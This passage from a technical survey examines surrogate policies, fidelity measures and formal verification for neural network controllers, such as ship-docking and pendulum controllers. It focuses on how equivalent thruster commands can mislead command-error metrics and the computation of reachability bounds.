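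For one class of models, an exact reduction is provably unique apart from its scale and offset. This would rule out the kind of ambiguity that affects attribution to commands. But the proof requires the reduction to remain exact under shifts to both states and actions, and the experiments shift only actions. The method also needs a simulator, since each dataset contains 10 million episodes. Collecting the table tennis data took about 3,400 processor-core hours.

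The size of the shifts limits what the method can detect. Kekić and colleagues chose shifts just large enough to begin reducing performance. If a Lunar Lander policy outputs −0.9 for the main engine, shifts with a standard deviation of 0.1 will almost never start it, so the command will appear to have no influence on the reward. A shift of 1 would start the engine at 55% power.

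## Surrogate policies and how to measure their fidelity

Attribution and counterfactual methods usually explain one decision at a time, whereas a surrogate policy approximates the whole network. The surrogate's explanations apply to the network only as far as the two agree, so researchers have to measure that agreement, usually by comparing the two policies' commands. When different commands can move the machine in the same way, this measure can rank a surrogate that moves the machine wrongly above one that moves it exactly as the network does.

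### Linear model trees

The surrogate in the docking studies is a *linear model tree*. It sorts situations by a series of yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the ship is within 50 metres of the berth. Each route through the conditions ends in a *leaf*, which contains one linear formula per command. Gjærum and colleagues build the tree as follows:

1. They run the network in the simulator and record its inputs and commands.
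2. For each leaf, starting with a single leaf that covers all the data, the algorithm tries conditions of the form "input *i* is at most *t*" for a grid of thresholds *t*. It fits linear formulas to the data on either side by least squares and keeps the condition with the smallest total squared error.
3. The algorithm splits the leaf that promises the largest improvement. Small random adjustments make each run produce a different tree.
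4. It repeats this until the tree has its maximum number of leaves, or until no split reduces the error while leaving enough data on both sides.

The procedure is greedy, so it can miss a good split that only becomes available after a poor one.

To explain a command, one follows the conditions to a leaf and inspects its formula. Suppose that the formula for one stern thruster is

$$f_1=20+0.5\,\tilde x-10\,u,$$

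in kilonewtons, with the distance to the berth in metres and the speed in metres per second. At 60 metres and 2 m/s, the distance contributes 30 kN, the speed −20 kN and the constant 20 kN, for a total of 30 kN. After scaling, the distance gets 60% of the credit and the speed −40%.

The constant gets no credit, and neither do the conditions that led to the leaf. If the tree uses this formula only when an obstacle is within 30 metres, the obstacle affects the command by determining which formula is used, but its credit is zero. A leaf whose formula is just a constant gives no attribution. Gjærum and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

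### Three docking studies

In their first docking study, Gjærum and colleagues built a tree with 681 leaves. The hardest part was getting a balanced data set. They let each new tree steer the ship, collected more data from the episodes in which it failed, and added that data when building the next tree. Over 1,000 episodes with random starting points, the mean error for each command was between 7.6% and 9.3% of its range. They stopped the episodes at step 800 because the ship has usually reached the berth by then. After that it repeats the same states, which the tree imitates well, so including them would have lowered the average error.

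When the tree steered, the ship hit an obstacle about 3% more often than when the network did. When only the tree failed, the two paths were typically still very similar. The paths differed most where the network failed too, and Gjærum and colleagues suggest using such disagreement to alert a human overseer.

Gjærum and colleagues also warn that explaining the five commands separately gives an incomplete picture, and the ship's behaviour at the berth illustrates this. There, the tree attributed every command mostly to the direction and distance of the nearest obstacle. They consider this correct because these inputs were changing while the distance to the berth was almost constant. They may well be right about the commands, but they do not report whether the changing commands also changed the net force.

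In their second study, Gjærum and colleagues made the algorithm look for splits first on the ship's position and heading relative to the berth, then on obstacles, and then on velocities. This gave smaller and more accurate trees, and a tree with 50 leaves took 118 seconds to build instead of 171. The table shows the mean absolute error of each command.

| Tree | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $\alpha_1$ | $\alpha_2$ | $f_3$ |
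|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, 681 leaves | 15.8 kN | 14.2 kN | 16.6° | 13.8° | 9.1 kN |
| Second study, unordered, 467 leaves | 11.9 kN | 9.0 kN | 7.9° | 14.1° | 3.8 kN |
| Second study, ordered, 100 leaves | 4.6 kN | 4.0 kN | 3.4° | 4.8° | 1.8 kN |
| Second study, ordered, 312 leaves | 3.6 kN | 3.3 kN | 2.5° | 3.7° | 1.3 kN |

The two studies are not exactly comparable. The second study tested on 150 other starting points and mentions no cut-off at step 800, so easy steps at the berth may have lowered its averages. This problem does not affect the comparison within the second study, where the ordered tree with 100 leaves was more accurate than the unordered tree with 467.

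Gjærum and colleagues recognised that command errors can be misleading on this ship, partly because small errors in several commands can add up to a large error in force. They therefore computed the net forces and turning moment for both the tree and the network, and plotted them for two episodes in which the network steered. They describe the results as very similar but not identical. They give no average error for the forces or the moment, so the two kinds of error cannot be compared numerically.

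The same command errors can produce very different force errors. Suppose both stern thrusters point straight ahead and the 312-leaf tree makes its average thrust errors of 3.55 and 3.33 kN. The mean error in the total forward force is 6.88 kN if the two errors always have the same sign, but can be as small as 0.22 kN if they always have opposite signs. An angle error of 3.7 degrees changes the sideways force by 6.4 kN if the thruster is pushing straight ahead with 100 kN, but has no effect if the thruster is idle.

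Gjærum and colleagues also compared paths and rewards. In one difficult test, the ship had to reverse and then straighten its heading. According to the paper's text, both ordered trees completed this docking and the unordered tree hit the harbour boundary, but the figure caption labels all three runs as failures. From another starting point, the tree with 312 leaves reached the berth by a different route from the network and earned less reward.

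A third study, published in 2023 and included in the thesis *Machine learning in robotics*, compared several ways of building model trees for robots. It found that a tree has to predict commands together to capture how those commands depend on each other. The first two studies had already used a single tree for all five commands, but mainly because this was simpler and faster than building five trees.

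### Why one tree for all commands helps

A property of least squares may partly explain this. If two formulas use the same inputs and data, the sum of their fitted commands equals the fit to the sum of the commands. Within a shared leaf, errors along a null direction therefore cancel in the net force, as long as that force is linear in the commands.

Take the vessel with two thrusters and a net force of $u_1+u_2$, and a policy that commands

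$$u_1=x_1+5|x_2|,\qquad u_2=x_1-5|x_2|.$$

The net force is always $2x_1$. If $x_2$ is evenly distributed between −1 and 1 and independent of $x_1$, a single leaf fits $u_1$ as $x_1+2.5$ and $u_2$ as $x_1-2.5$. Each command is wrong by up to 2.5, but the errors cancel, so the net force is exactly right.

Now suppose that each command has its own tree, and only the tree for $u_1$ splits at $x_2=0$. That tree reproduces $u_1$ exactly, while the other still predicts $x_1-2.5$. The predicted total force becomes $2x_1+5|x_2|-2.5$, which is wrong by up to 2.5, so the split has made the force less accurate even though it made the commands more accurate.

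The cancellation does not extend to thruster angles, because the force is not linear in them. It also fails if the algorithm simplifies the formulas for different commands separately. On a vessel where $F=2u_1+u_2$, suppose an input has coefficients of 0.04 in the formula for $u_1$ and −0.08 in the formula for $u_2$, so its effects on the force cancel. If the algorithm deletes all coefficients smaller than 0.05 in magnitude, it removes only the first, and the input now affects the force.

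### ORCAID

The docking trees split on one input at a time, which is inefficient if a boundary depends on two inputs together. For example, a ship may have to brake when its distance $\tilde x$ from the berth in metres is at most 20 times its speed $u$ in metres per second. An ordinary tree has to approximate this slanted boundary with many steps, but an *oblique* tree can use the condition $\tilde x\le 20u$ directly.

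*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) builds surrogates from such conditions. It first runs the original policy, groups the visited states into clusters and adds small random changes to the cluster centres. This gives rarely visited regions more weight and covers states slightly off the original path. The original policy then supplies the command for each resulting state.

To find each split, the algorithm draws many random planes through recorded states and keeps the best one. If the error is still too large, it refines that plane with an evolutionary search. In each leaf, it fits one linear formula per command and deletes inputs that contribute little. It then merges neighbouring regions if a single formula per command fits them almost as well, for example if the error in each region rises by less than 5%. The result is a list of rules. For Mountain Car, where a car must build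 up momentum to climb out of a valley, one model has only two rules and performs as well as the original policy.

A surrogate's small errors can take the machine into states that the original policy never visited, where the errors may grow. ORCAID counters this with DAgger (dataset aggregation). The surrogate controls the machine, and the original policy labels each visited state with the command it would have given. States where the two commands differ greatly go into the training data for the next surrogate. The cycle ends when no large differences remain or the reward falls.

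Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested ORCAID on nine simulated tasks and compared it with ordinary decision trees, which predict a constant command in each leaf, and with two rule-learning methods, Cubist and RuleFit. All the methods used DAgger. In the table, return is a percentage of the original policy's return, and error is the mean squared command error on test data, multiplied by 1,000. Errors are comparable only within a row because the tasks have different command ranges. Size is the number of conditions plus the number of nonzero coefficients in the conditions and formulas, or the equivalent for a decision tree.

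| Task | Commands | ORCAID return | ORCAID error | ORCAID size | Tree return | Tree error | Tree size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 1 | 98% | 17 | 24 | 99% | 20 | 185 |
| Pendulum | 1 | 92% | 24 | 59 | 93% | 37 | 1,625 |
| Lunar Lander | 2 | 90% | 71 | 316 | 39% | 102 | 4,099 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 1 | 84% | 15 | 19 | 85% | 7 | 848 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 1 | 103% | 12 | 146 | 5% | 42 | 4,147 |
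| Reacher | 2 | 80% | 3 | 457 | 56% | 7 | 3,328 |
| Swimmer | 2 | 90% | 59 | 62 | 95% | 58 | 2,384 |
| Hopper | 3 | 89% | 51 | 720 | 17% | 56 | 4,238 |
| Half Cheetah | 6 | 78% | 51 | 3,215 | 47% | 72 | 6,032 |

ORCAID's models were smaller than the decision trees and Cubist's models on all nine tasks. Cubist had a lower command error on seven of them. On Half Cheetah, it reached 85% of the original return with a size of 7,500. RuleFit's models were often smaller still but usually performed worse. One exception was Hopper, where RuleFit reached 85% with a size of 287.

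Size is only a rough guide to how easy a model is to understand. A person can check the two rules for Mountain Car but could hardly check the 3,215 items for Half Cheetah. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also had six language models rate the surrogates on 15 questions about interpretability. The ratings mostly favoured ORCAID, but no human users took part.

Most of the nine tasks do not test the effect of equivalent actions. Four have a single command, and in Reacher, Swimmer, Hopper and Half Cheetah each command turns its own joint. Lunar Lander is different because it has dead bands, and there ORCAID can choose new training data poorly. ORCAID keeps a state if the squared distance between the two actions exceeds half the length of the action range. For Lunar Lander, this threshold is 1.41. The actions (−0.95, 0.45) and (−0.05, −0.45) have a squared distance of 1.62, so ORCAID keeps the state,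 although neither action fires an engine. The actions (−0.05, 0) and (0.9, 0) have a squared distance of 0.90, so ORCAID discards the state, although the second action fires the main engine at 95% power. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues do not report how often such cases occur.

### When command error ranks surrogates wrongly

On the vessel with a net force of $u_1+u_2$, suppose that one surrogate's commands are always wrong by (3, −3) and another's by (0.5, 0.5). The first surrogate still produces the correct force because its two errors cancel, while the second gets the force wrong by 1. Command error nevertheless favors the second surrogate, because its error is $\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2}=0.71$ and the first's is $\sqrt{3^2+3^2}=4.24$, about six times as large.

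The reverse mistake is limited. For any command error *e* on this vessel,

$$|e_1+e_2|\le\sqrt2\,\lVert e\rVert,$$

so a very small command error guarantees a small force error. A large command error leaves the force error open. Command error can thus make a good surrogate look bad, but a surrogate with almost no command error is safe to accept as an imitation of the force. This matters in practice because surrogates small enough to read usually have substantial errors.

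Minimising command error also affects how the algorithm uses its limited number of leaves. In the example with $|x_2|$, a single leaf reproduces the force exactly but gives a mean squared error of 2.1 in each command. The algorithm therefore splits at $x_2=0$, which reduces this error to zero. The two resulting leaves produce the same force, $2x_1$, but their formulas give weight to $x_2$, which has no effect on the force. ORCAID would not merge these leaves, because no single linear formula fits the commands in both.

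Fitting the tree to the net force instead would avoid the split. For the docking ship, the tree would then predict two forces and a moment rather than five commands. No published docking study appears to have tried this. The surrogate would need a separate control allocation step to steer the ship, and it would not show how the network divides the force among the thrusters.

### A leaf that covers two equivalent settings

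A surrogate can also get the movement wrong by averaging different settings that have the same effect. In the earlier example, a thruster produces the same sideways push with 50 kN at +90 degrees as with −50 kN at −90 degrees, but the average of these settings produces no force. A linear formula has a similar problem, although it doesn't simply take the average.

Suppose the policy uses the positive setting when an input *x* is above zero and the negative setting when it is below. If *x* is evenly distributed between −1 and 1 and one leaf covers the whole range, least squares gives

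$$f=75x\ \text{kN},\qquad \alpha=135x\ \text{degrees}.$$

The original policy always pushes sideways with 50 kN and never forwards. The surrogate behaves as follows, with its angle limited to 90 degrees:

| *x* | Surrogate's command | Sideways force | Forward force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 kN at 0° | 0 kN | 0 kN |
| 0.2 | 15 kN at 27° | 7 kN | 13 kN |
| 0.5 | 37.5 kN at 67.5° | 35 kN | 14 kN |
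| 0.67 | 50 kN at 90° | 50 kN | 0 kN |
| 1 | 75 kN at 90° | 75 kN | 0 kN |

The force is correct only around *x* = 0.67 and *x* = −0.67. The surrogate also appears to use *x* to set the strength of the push, whereas the original uses *x* only to choose between two equivalent settings.

A split at *x* = 0 would solve the problem, but the algorithm may not make it if it reaches its leaf limit or has too little data. The ordered docking trees also try velocities last, so a switch that depends on speed could remain inside a leaf. An oblique tree can follow a switch that depends on several inputs with fewer leaves. A tree fitted to the force needs no split, because the sideways force is constant. It is unknown whether the docking network switches between settings in this way.

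### Four measures of fidelity

Let $\hat\pi$ be the surrogate of a policy $\pi$. *Command error* is the average distance between $\hat\pi(s)$ and $\pi(s)$ over a set of test states. *Effect error* is the average distance between the effects of these two actions in $s$. *Trajectory distance* compares the paths the machine follows under each policy from the same starting point, for example by averaging the distance between the two positions over all time steps. The fourth measure is the surrogate's *return* as a share of the original's.

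| Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Command error | Whether errors cancel, and whether they accumulate |
| Effect error | Whether errors accumulate, and how the actuators share the work |
| Trajectory distance | How the actuators share the work, and whether a different path is just as good |
| Return | Any difference that the reward does not register |

Effect error corrects the ranking in the previous example, but it covers only one step. Suppose the vessel weighs 6,000 tonnes, the errors are in kilonewtons, and neither water resistance nor feedback reduces the drift. A third surrogate has the same error as the second surrogate, except that the error's sign reverses once per second.

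| Error in $(u_1,u_2)$ | Command error | Force error | Drift after five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −3) throughout | 4.24 kN | 0 kN | 0 m |
| (0.5, 0.5) throughout | 0.71 kN | 1 kN | 7.5 m |
| (0.5, 0.5), sign reversing every second | 0.71 kN | 1 kN | 2.5 cm |

The last two surrogates have identical command and effect errors, but one drifts 300 times as far as the other.

Trajectory distance includes this drift, but it can exaggerate other differences. If a surrogate follows the same route at 2 m/s but five seconds late, it is 10 metres away from the original at every step. If it passes an obstacle on the other side, the distance is large even when both routes are safe. For the docking ship, the result also depends heavily on the starting points, since an error that is harmless in open water can cause a collision near the harbour boundary.

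Return measures how well the surrogate performs the task, not how closely it imitates the original policy. On Inverted Double Pendulum, ORCAID's surrogates earned 103% of the original return, so they outperformed the policy they were meant to copy. Adding a constant to every reward also changes the percentage, even though both policies behave as before. For example, if the original earns 100 and the surrogate earns 90, each over 100 steps, the ratio is 90%. Adding 1 to the reward at each step raises it to 95%.

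Lopez-Miguel and colleagues found that a surrogate with a lower command error can earn a much lower return. On Hopper, decision trees had an error of 56 and earned 17% of the original return, while RuleFit had an error of 77 and earned 85%. On Inverted Double Pendulum, ORCAID and Cubist both had an error of 12, but Cubist earned only 69%. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues attribute such differences to small errors that accumulate and lead to different trajectories. Equivalent actions are an unlikely cause here, since Inverted Double Pendulum has one command and Hopper's three motors each drive a separate joint. These results are good evidence that command error is a poor guide to performance, but no published study appears to have measured how often equivalent actions make it a worse guide.

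The best measure depends on the surrogate's purpose. Gjærum and colleagues run their tree alongside the network, which continues to steer the ship, so the tree's errors can't accumulate. Trajectory distance and return therefore test the tree under conditions that never arise in use. Effect error in the states that the network visits is the best measure if people use the tree to understand how the ship moves. Command error is more relevant if they use it to study fuel consumption, wear or the effect of a failed thruster, because it reflects how the network uses each actuator. Trajectory distance and return become important when the surrogate replaces the network. Gjærum and colleagues consider this option because the attributions would then be exactly correct for the controller in use.

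None of the four measures tests the attributions themselves. If the distance in metres is always 20 times the speed in metres per second during an approach, the formulas $0.5\tilde x$ and $10u$ give the same commands, forces, paths and returns on those approaches, even though the first depends only on distance and the second only on speed. Finding out which input the network uses requires changing one input without the other and querying the network again.

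### Matching actions to learned behaviours

Some explanation methods divide recorded data into a few behaviours, such as holding position and moving ahead, and train a model of each. They then assign a new action to the behaviour whose model predicts it with the smallest squared error. These methods therefore have the same problem as command error.

Suppose that, on the vessel with two thrusters, the model for holding position predicts (5, −5) and the model for moving ahead predicts (3, 3). The policy's action is (8, −2), which has a net force of 6, the same as (3, 3).

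| Behaviour | Predicted action | Net force | Squared action distance | Squared force distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding position | (5, −5) | 0 | 18 | 36 |
| Moving ahead | (3, 3) | 6 | 50 | 0 |

Comparing actions by distance gives the explanation that the vessel is holding position, even though it is accelerating ahead. Comparing forces gives the correct behaviour. The thrusters do push against each other, as they do when the vessel holds position, so the first explanation would be reasonable if the behaviours described how the policy uses its thrusters instead of how the vessel moves.

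## What can be verified, and at which level

Fidelity measures compare controllers on a sample of states, so a controller can do well on all of them and still fail in a state that nobody tried. Formal verification replaces the sample with a proof that covers every state in a chosen region. The proof can concern three different things:

- **Bounds on the network's output:** each command stays within given limits for all inputs in the region.
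- **Agreement between two controllers:** both give the same commands, or commands with the same effect, for all inputs in the region.
- **A property of the closed loop:** for example, the ship never touches the quay from any starting state in the region.

A statement about commands can be true of one controller and false of another that moves the vessel identically. Controllers A and B from the section on feature attribution both send $x_1$ to each of two thrusters, but B also adds $5x_2$ to one command and subtracts it from the other. The net force is $2x_1$ in either case, so any statement about the vessel's path that is true of one controller is true of the other. But if $x_1$ lies between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ between −1 and 1, the statement "no command exceeds 2" is true of A and false of B.

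### How reachability analysis works

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one step of the closed loop as

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\bigl(F(x_t)+B\,u(x_t)+\epsilon_t\bigr)\,\delta .$$

*F* describes how the machine moves without commands, *u* is the network, and the matrix *B* converts commands into their effect. The disturbance $\epsilon_t$ can take any value in a known set, and δ is the time step. The system has the *avoid* property if no trajectory enters an unsafe state within a given number of steps.

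Nobody can simulate every starting state, because there are infinitely many. *Reachability analysis* follows a whole set of states at once:

1. Start with a box that contains all permitted starting states, such as every position 50 to 60 metres from the berth combined with every speed from 0 to 1 m/s.
2. Compute limits on each variable of the next state that hold for every state in the box, every command the network gives there and every possible disturbance. These limits form a new box.
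3. Repeat this for each time step.
4. Check whether any box overlaps the quay. If none does, no trajectory can touch the quay within the time covered.

The boxes usually contain states that the machine cannot reach, so an overlap with the quay does not show whether the machine can hit it. Proving that the property is false requires an actual trajectory that hits the quay. Searching for one is called *falsification*, and *NExG* (Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala, 2022) describes a way to guide the search with simulations. The verifier in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) first searches for a counterexample and then tries to compute bounds that prove the property. If it runs out of time, the result is "unknown".

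Akinwande and colleagues' tool, CLIPPER, divides the problem whenever its bounds are too loose. It can split the range of a state variable at any time step, or the input range of one of the network's hidden units. Either split tightens the bounds because the functions are closer to linear within each part. By default, CLIPPER keeps only a box after each step. A slower mode keeps linear formulas in terms of the starting state and the disturbances, which preserve how the variables depend on each other.

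Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from a 2025 competition for verifying neural control systems. The required property is false in four of them. CLIPPER proved the property in six of the other eight and computed reachable sets for the four where it is false. The best competing tool, CORA, solved eight of the 12. None of the six tools solved the quadrotor problem or the two-dimensional spacecraft docking problem.

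The spacecraft problem has four state variables and 40 time steps, whereas the docking ship of Gjærum and colleagues has six state variables and its episodes can last 2,500 steps. The ship also turns, and boxes fit poorly around a set of states that rotates. Akinwande and colleagues suggest that this poor fit is why CORA did better than CLIPPER on steered vehicles. These tools therefore probably cannot yet produce a proof for a complete docking. Such a proof would also have to exclude some starting points, because the docking network failed in some of its simulated episodes.

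For proofs without a time limit, engineers often use a *Lyapunov function*. This is a function *V* that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and that decreases at every step:

$$V\bigl(f(x,\pi(x))\bigr)<V(x)\quad\text{for every } x \text{ other than the target.}$$

The Lyapunov condition depends on the policy only through the next state. If controllers A and B produce the same next state from every state, a Lyapunov function that proves A stable also proves B stable.

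### Separate bounds lose information

A and B also have the same exact sets of reachable states, but the sets a tool computes for them may differ. This can happen when the tool first finds the range of each command and then adds the ranges to get the force.

| Controller | Range of each command | Force from added ranges | True force |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | [0, 1] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| B | [−5, 6] | [−10, 12] | [0, 2] |

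A force of 12 would require both of B's commands to be 6 at the same time. One command reaches 6 only when $x_2$ is 1 and the other only when $x_2$ is −1, so this cannot happen. The two separate ranges do not show that the commands reach 6 at different values of $x_2$.

Suppose the vessel is at rest with a quay 2 metres ahead, and one unit of force accelerates it by 1 m/s². Under either controller it advances at most 1 metre in the first second. Adding the ranges gives the same 1-metre limit for A but a 6-metre limit for B. The tool can therefore prove that A does not touch the quay in that second, but its result for B is inconclusive. Replacing the factor 5 in controller B with a larger number *c* widens the computed range to [−2*c*, 2 + 2*c*] but does not change the true force.

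The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes early work that computed bounds for a network and passed them to a separate reachability tool. It notes that early approaches often produced reachable sets that were much too large. Equivalent actions are only one possible cause, and the survey does not measure how much they contribute.

One remedy is *joint bounds*, which keep each command as a formula in the inputs. Li and colleagues' verifier encloses every function between two linear formulas, and the enclosure is exact when the function is already linear. Controller B's commands therefore remain $x_1+5x_2$ and $x_1-5x_2$, and their sum, $2x_1$, has the correct range of [0, 2].

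The other remedy is to fold the effect map into the network's last layer. If *h* contains the values of the last hidden units, the commands are $Wh+b$ and the force is

$$B(Wh+b)=(BW)h+Bb .$$

A new last layer with weights *BW* outputs the force directly. Multiplying by *B* removes any contribution along a null direction from the weights before the tool computes any bounds.

The two remedies differ when the commands are nonlinear. Take the policy from the section on surrogates that commands

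$$u_1=x_1+5|x_2|,\qquad u_2=x_1-5|x_2| .$$

For $x_2$ between −1 and 1, the best constant limits on $|x_2|$ are 0 and 1, and sloping lines do not improve the result here. Bounding each command separately and then adding the bounds gives a force between $2x_1-5$ and $2x_1+5$, or [−5, 7] overall. In the folded layer, the weight of $|x_2|$ is 5 − 5 = 0, so the range is again exactly [0, 2].

Folding has this benefit only if both commands use the same hidden units. A network that computes $|x_2|$ twice, in different units, has a weight of 5 on one copy and −5 on the other, so the tool bounds each copy separately. Splitting the region at $x_2=0$ solves the problem, because $|x_2|$ is linear on each side.

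CLIPPER and Li and colleagues' verifier can both represent the network and the machine as a single chain of calculations, so they can include the effect map. For the docking ship, this map contains sines, cosines and products, because a thruster's force depends on its angle. Li and colleagues' verifier supports these operations, but its bounds for them are no longer exact.

Verification is harder when equivalent settings lie far apart. If a policy switches a thruster between 50 kN at +90 degrees and −50 kN at −90 degrees, any convex set containing both commands also contains their midpoint, which produces no force. A tool that uses such a set cannot prove that the thruster keeps pushing. Here too, the tool has to split the region where the policy switches.

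### Agreement between two controllers

A verifier can compare two controllers by including both networks in one calculation and bounding the difference in their commands, $u_A(x)-u_B(x)$, or in the effect of those commands, $B\,(u_A(x)-u_B(x))$. For controllers A and B, each command differs by up to 5, but the force is always the same. Matching commands are therefore sufficient but not necessary for matching behaviour.

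Controllers A and B produce the same physical behavior if they start in the same state and have the same effect in every state that A can reach, even if they differ elsewhere. This assumes that neither policy receives its own earlier commands as an input.

The same construction can check an explanation. Suppose effect attribution gives $x_2$ no credit for the force in a few states. An engineer could include controller B twice in one calculation, with the same $x_1$ but different values of $x_2$, and bound the difference in force. The difference is zero throughout the region, which proves that $x_2$ has no influence on the force there. The same calculation for the first command gives a difference of up to 10. This procedure follows from the definitions, but it is an open question how tight the bounds would be for a large trained network.

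### Carrying a proof from a surrogate to the original

A surrogate policy is often much easier to verify than the network it imitates. The proof applies to the original only if the surrogate's errors are small enough, and the equation for one step of the closed loop determines what "small enough" means. Let *u* be the original and $\hat u$ the surrogate. The original's next state is

$$x+\bigl(F(x)+B\hat u(x)+[\,B(u(x)-\hat u(x))+\epsilon\,]\bigr)\,\delta ,$$

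so the error in the surrogate's effect acts like an additional disturbance. Suppose the proof for the surrogate allows for all disturbances in a set *E*. It carries over to the original if

$$B\bigl(u(x)-\hat u(x)\bigr)+\epsilon\in E$$

for every disturbance ε that can really occur and every state *x* that the surrogate can reach under the disturbances in *E*. Every trajectory of the original is then among the trajectories that the proof covers.

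The condition limits the error in the physical effect, not the error in the commands. For the surrogate from the previous section whose commands are always off by (3, −3), the errors cancel, so its proof carries over without any extra margin. The surrogate whose commands are always off by (0.5, 0.5) needs a margin of 1. An engineer who knew only the length of each error vector would have to multiply it by √2 to be safe, which would give a margin of 6 instead of 0 for the first surrogate and still 1 for the second.

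The condition must also hold in the worst case. The docking studies report mean errors, which do not limit the error in any particular state. *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2023) solves a similar problem for networks that imitate a machine's dynamics. Its method divides the states and commands into a finite grid, computes the network's error at every grid point, and widens all the predictions by an amount based on the largest errors, so that no true outcome can lie outside the prediction. Because one badly predicted point widens every prediction, the paper also presents a version that stores the exceptions in a table.

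### Bad trajectories that averages conceal

Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) showed in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* that a good average return can hide serious flaws in a controller. They trained deep networks to swing up a pendulum and to balance a pole on a cart, then imitated these networks with much smaller networks and short formulas, which they adjusted to increase their returns. The table shows mean returns for the pendulum over 100 episodes of 200 steps, where 0 is the best possible score. The two simulators use the same time step and differ only in whether they compute the next angle from the new or the old velocity.

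| Controller | Simulator used in training | Other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −138 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | −157 | −304 |
| Formula from earlier research | −150 | −703 |
| Cyranka and colleagues' formula | −165 | −659 |

In the original simulator, all four controllers look almost equally good. Cyranka and colleagues then searched for starting states that led to especially poor results. In that simulator, the worst run they found over 1,000 steps scored −426 for the deep network and −9,870 for one of their formulas. Some formulas kept the pendulum cycling, so it never came to rest upright.

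They proved that these cycles exist, so rounding errors in the simulation cannot explain them. The proof starts from an approximate cycle found by computer and writes the exact cycle as the solution to a system of equations. Interval arithmetic, which tracks upper and lower bounds on every number, then shows that the system has exactly one solution close to the approximation. The deep network for the cart also had cycles, but they were small oscillations around good positions. For that network, which is slightly smaller than the docking network, the intervals grew too quickly to give rigorous scores for its long runs.

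These tasks have only one command, so null directions did not cause the differences. But clipping does make some commands equivalent, because the pendulum's motor receives at most 2 units of torque in either direction. The formula from earlier research divides by the cosine of the angle, which is close to zero when the pendulum is nearly horizontal. With the pendulum at rest, the formula's raw output is about −83 at 80 degrees from upright and about 69 at 100 degrees, but the motor receives −2 and 2. Comparing raw outputs to judge such a surrogate would therefore mostly measure differences that clipping removes.

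Newer tools are much faster, but they check a different property. CLIPPER computed the reachable sets for a pendulum problem in 0.2 seconds, but that problem covers 20 time steps, whereas a pendulum caught in a stable cycle fails for as long as the controller runs. Proofs about a simulated machine also depend on the simulator. Akinwande and colleagues convert each machine's continuous motion into discrete steps before verifying it, so their proofs are about the discrete version.

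### Permitted sets instead of a single correct command

Many requirements can be met by more than one action. A *set-valued controller* assigns to each state the set of all acceptable actions. A policy meets the requirement if its action always belongs to this set.

Majumdar and colleagues construct such controllers by working backwards from the target. They first find every state from which some command is certain to lead into the target despite disturbances, and record all such commands. They then look for states from which some command is certain to lead into the states already found, and repeat this until they find no more. They exclude every state that overlaps an obstacle.

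Majumdar and colleagues give an example in which a machine can move by a whole number of cells in either direction. The commands −3, −2, 2 and 3 are all acceptable, but their average, 0, is not, so a network trained to predict an average command could choose one that the controller rules out. Majumdar and colleagues instead train the network to score every possible command, and they use the one with the highest score. They count an error only if that command is outside the permitted set. After training, they check every state on the grid and store a correct command for each state where the network fails. The network and this table together needed on average about 7,000 times less memory than the original controller.

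Permitted sets are larger than equivalence classes. For example, the commands −3 and 2 move the machine to different places, but both are acceptable. Whether an action is acceptable depends only on where it can lead, so equivalent actions are either all acceptable or all unacceptable. Each permitted set therefore consists of complete equivalence classes.

Stating the permitted set in terms of the effect helps avoid rejecting acceptable actions. Suppose the net force on the two-thruster vessel must not exceed 1 near the quay. The commands (6, −5) are permitted because they add up to 1. A rule that limits each command to 0.5 would also keep the vessel safe, but it would reject (6, −5) and many other acceptable actions. It would reject controller B in many states where it would accept controller A, even though both move the vessel identically.

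The requirement explains why an action had to come from the permitted set, but not why the policy chose one action in the set over another. In Majumdar and colleagues' example, the safety requirement doesn't explain why the machine moved by 2 cells rather than by −3.

### When the machine changes

Two actions are equivalent only under a particular effect map, and a fault changes that map. The table gives the net force at $x=(1,1)$, where A commands (1, 1) and B commands (6, −4).

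| Condition of the vessel | Force under A | Force under B |
|---|---|---|
| Both thrusters work | 2 | 2 |
| The second thruster has failed | 1 | 6 |
| Each thruster is limited to 3 in either direction | 2 | 0 |

Suppose again that the vessel is at rest 2 metres from the quay, and that both inputs stay at 1 for one second. With both thrusters working, it advances 1 metre under either controller. With the second thruster broken, it advances half a metre under A, but B drives it into the quay. The proof for the intact vessel was correct but does not cover the damaged one.

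Lowering the thrust limit to 3 creates the opposite danger, because clipping turns B's commands into (3, −3), which cancel. If the vessel needs the original net force to brake, A stops it as planned but B doesn't slow it at all. For inputs in the usual ranges, B's net force still lies between 0 and 2, so checking its overall range would not reveal the problem. Finding it requires comparing the two controllers' forces for each input.

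For linear effect maps, there is a simple test. Let *B* describe the intact machine and *B′* the damaged one. Two controllers still have the same effect after the fault if the difference *d* between their commands satisfies both

$$Bd=0\quad\text{and}\quad B'd=0 .$$

For the two-thruster vessel, *B* is (1, 1) and *B′* is (1, 0), so only a difference of zero satisfies both equations. Machines with more actuators can retain some equivalent actions. If a horizontal thruster fails on Chin and colleagues' underwater vehicle, equal increases in thrust from the remaining three no longer cancel, but equal increases from all four vertical thrusters still do.

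Two controllers that give identical commands for identical inputs will move identical machines in the same way after any fault, as long as both machines have the same fault. Requiring only the same physical effect leaves more controllers to choose from, but an engineer has to verify that the effects still match for every fault that matters. For the underwater vehicle, checking the failure of each thruster on its own would take eight more analyses.

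The same reasoning applies to safety filters. The filter described earlier, which limits two stern thrusters to a combined 60 kN near a quay, turns the outputs (50, 30) and (70, 50) into the same action. Without the filter, these outputs would push the ship forward with different forces.

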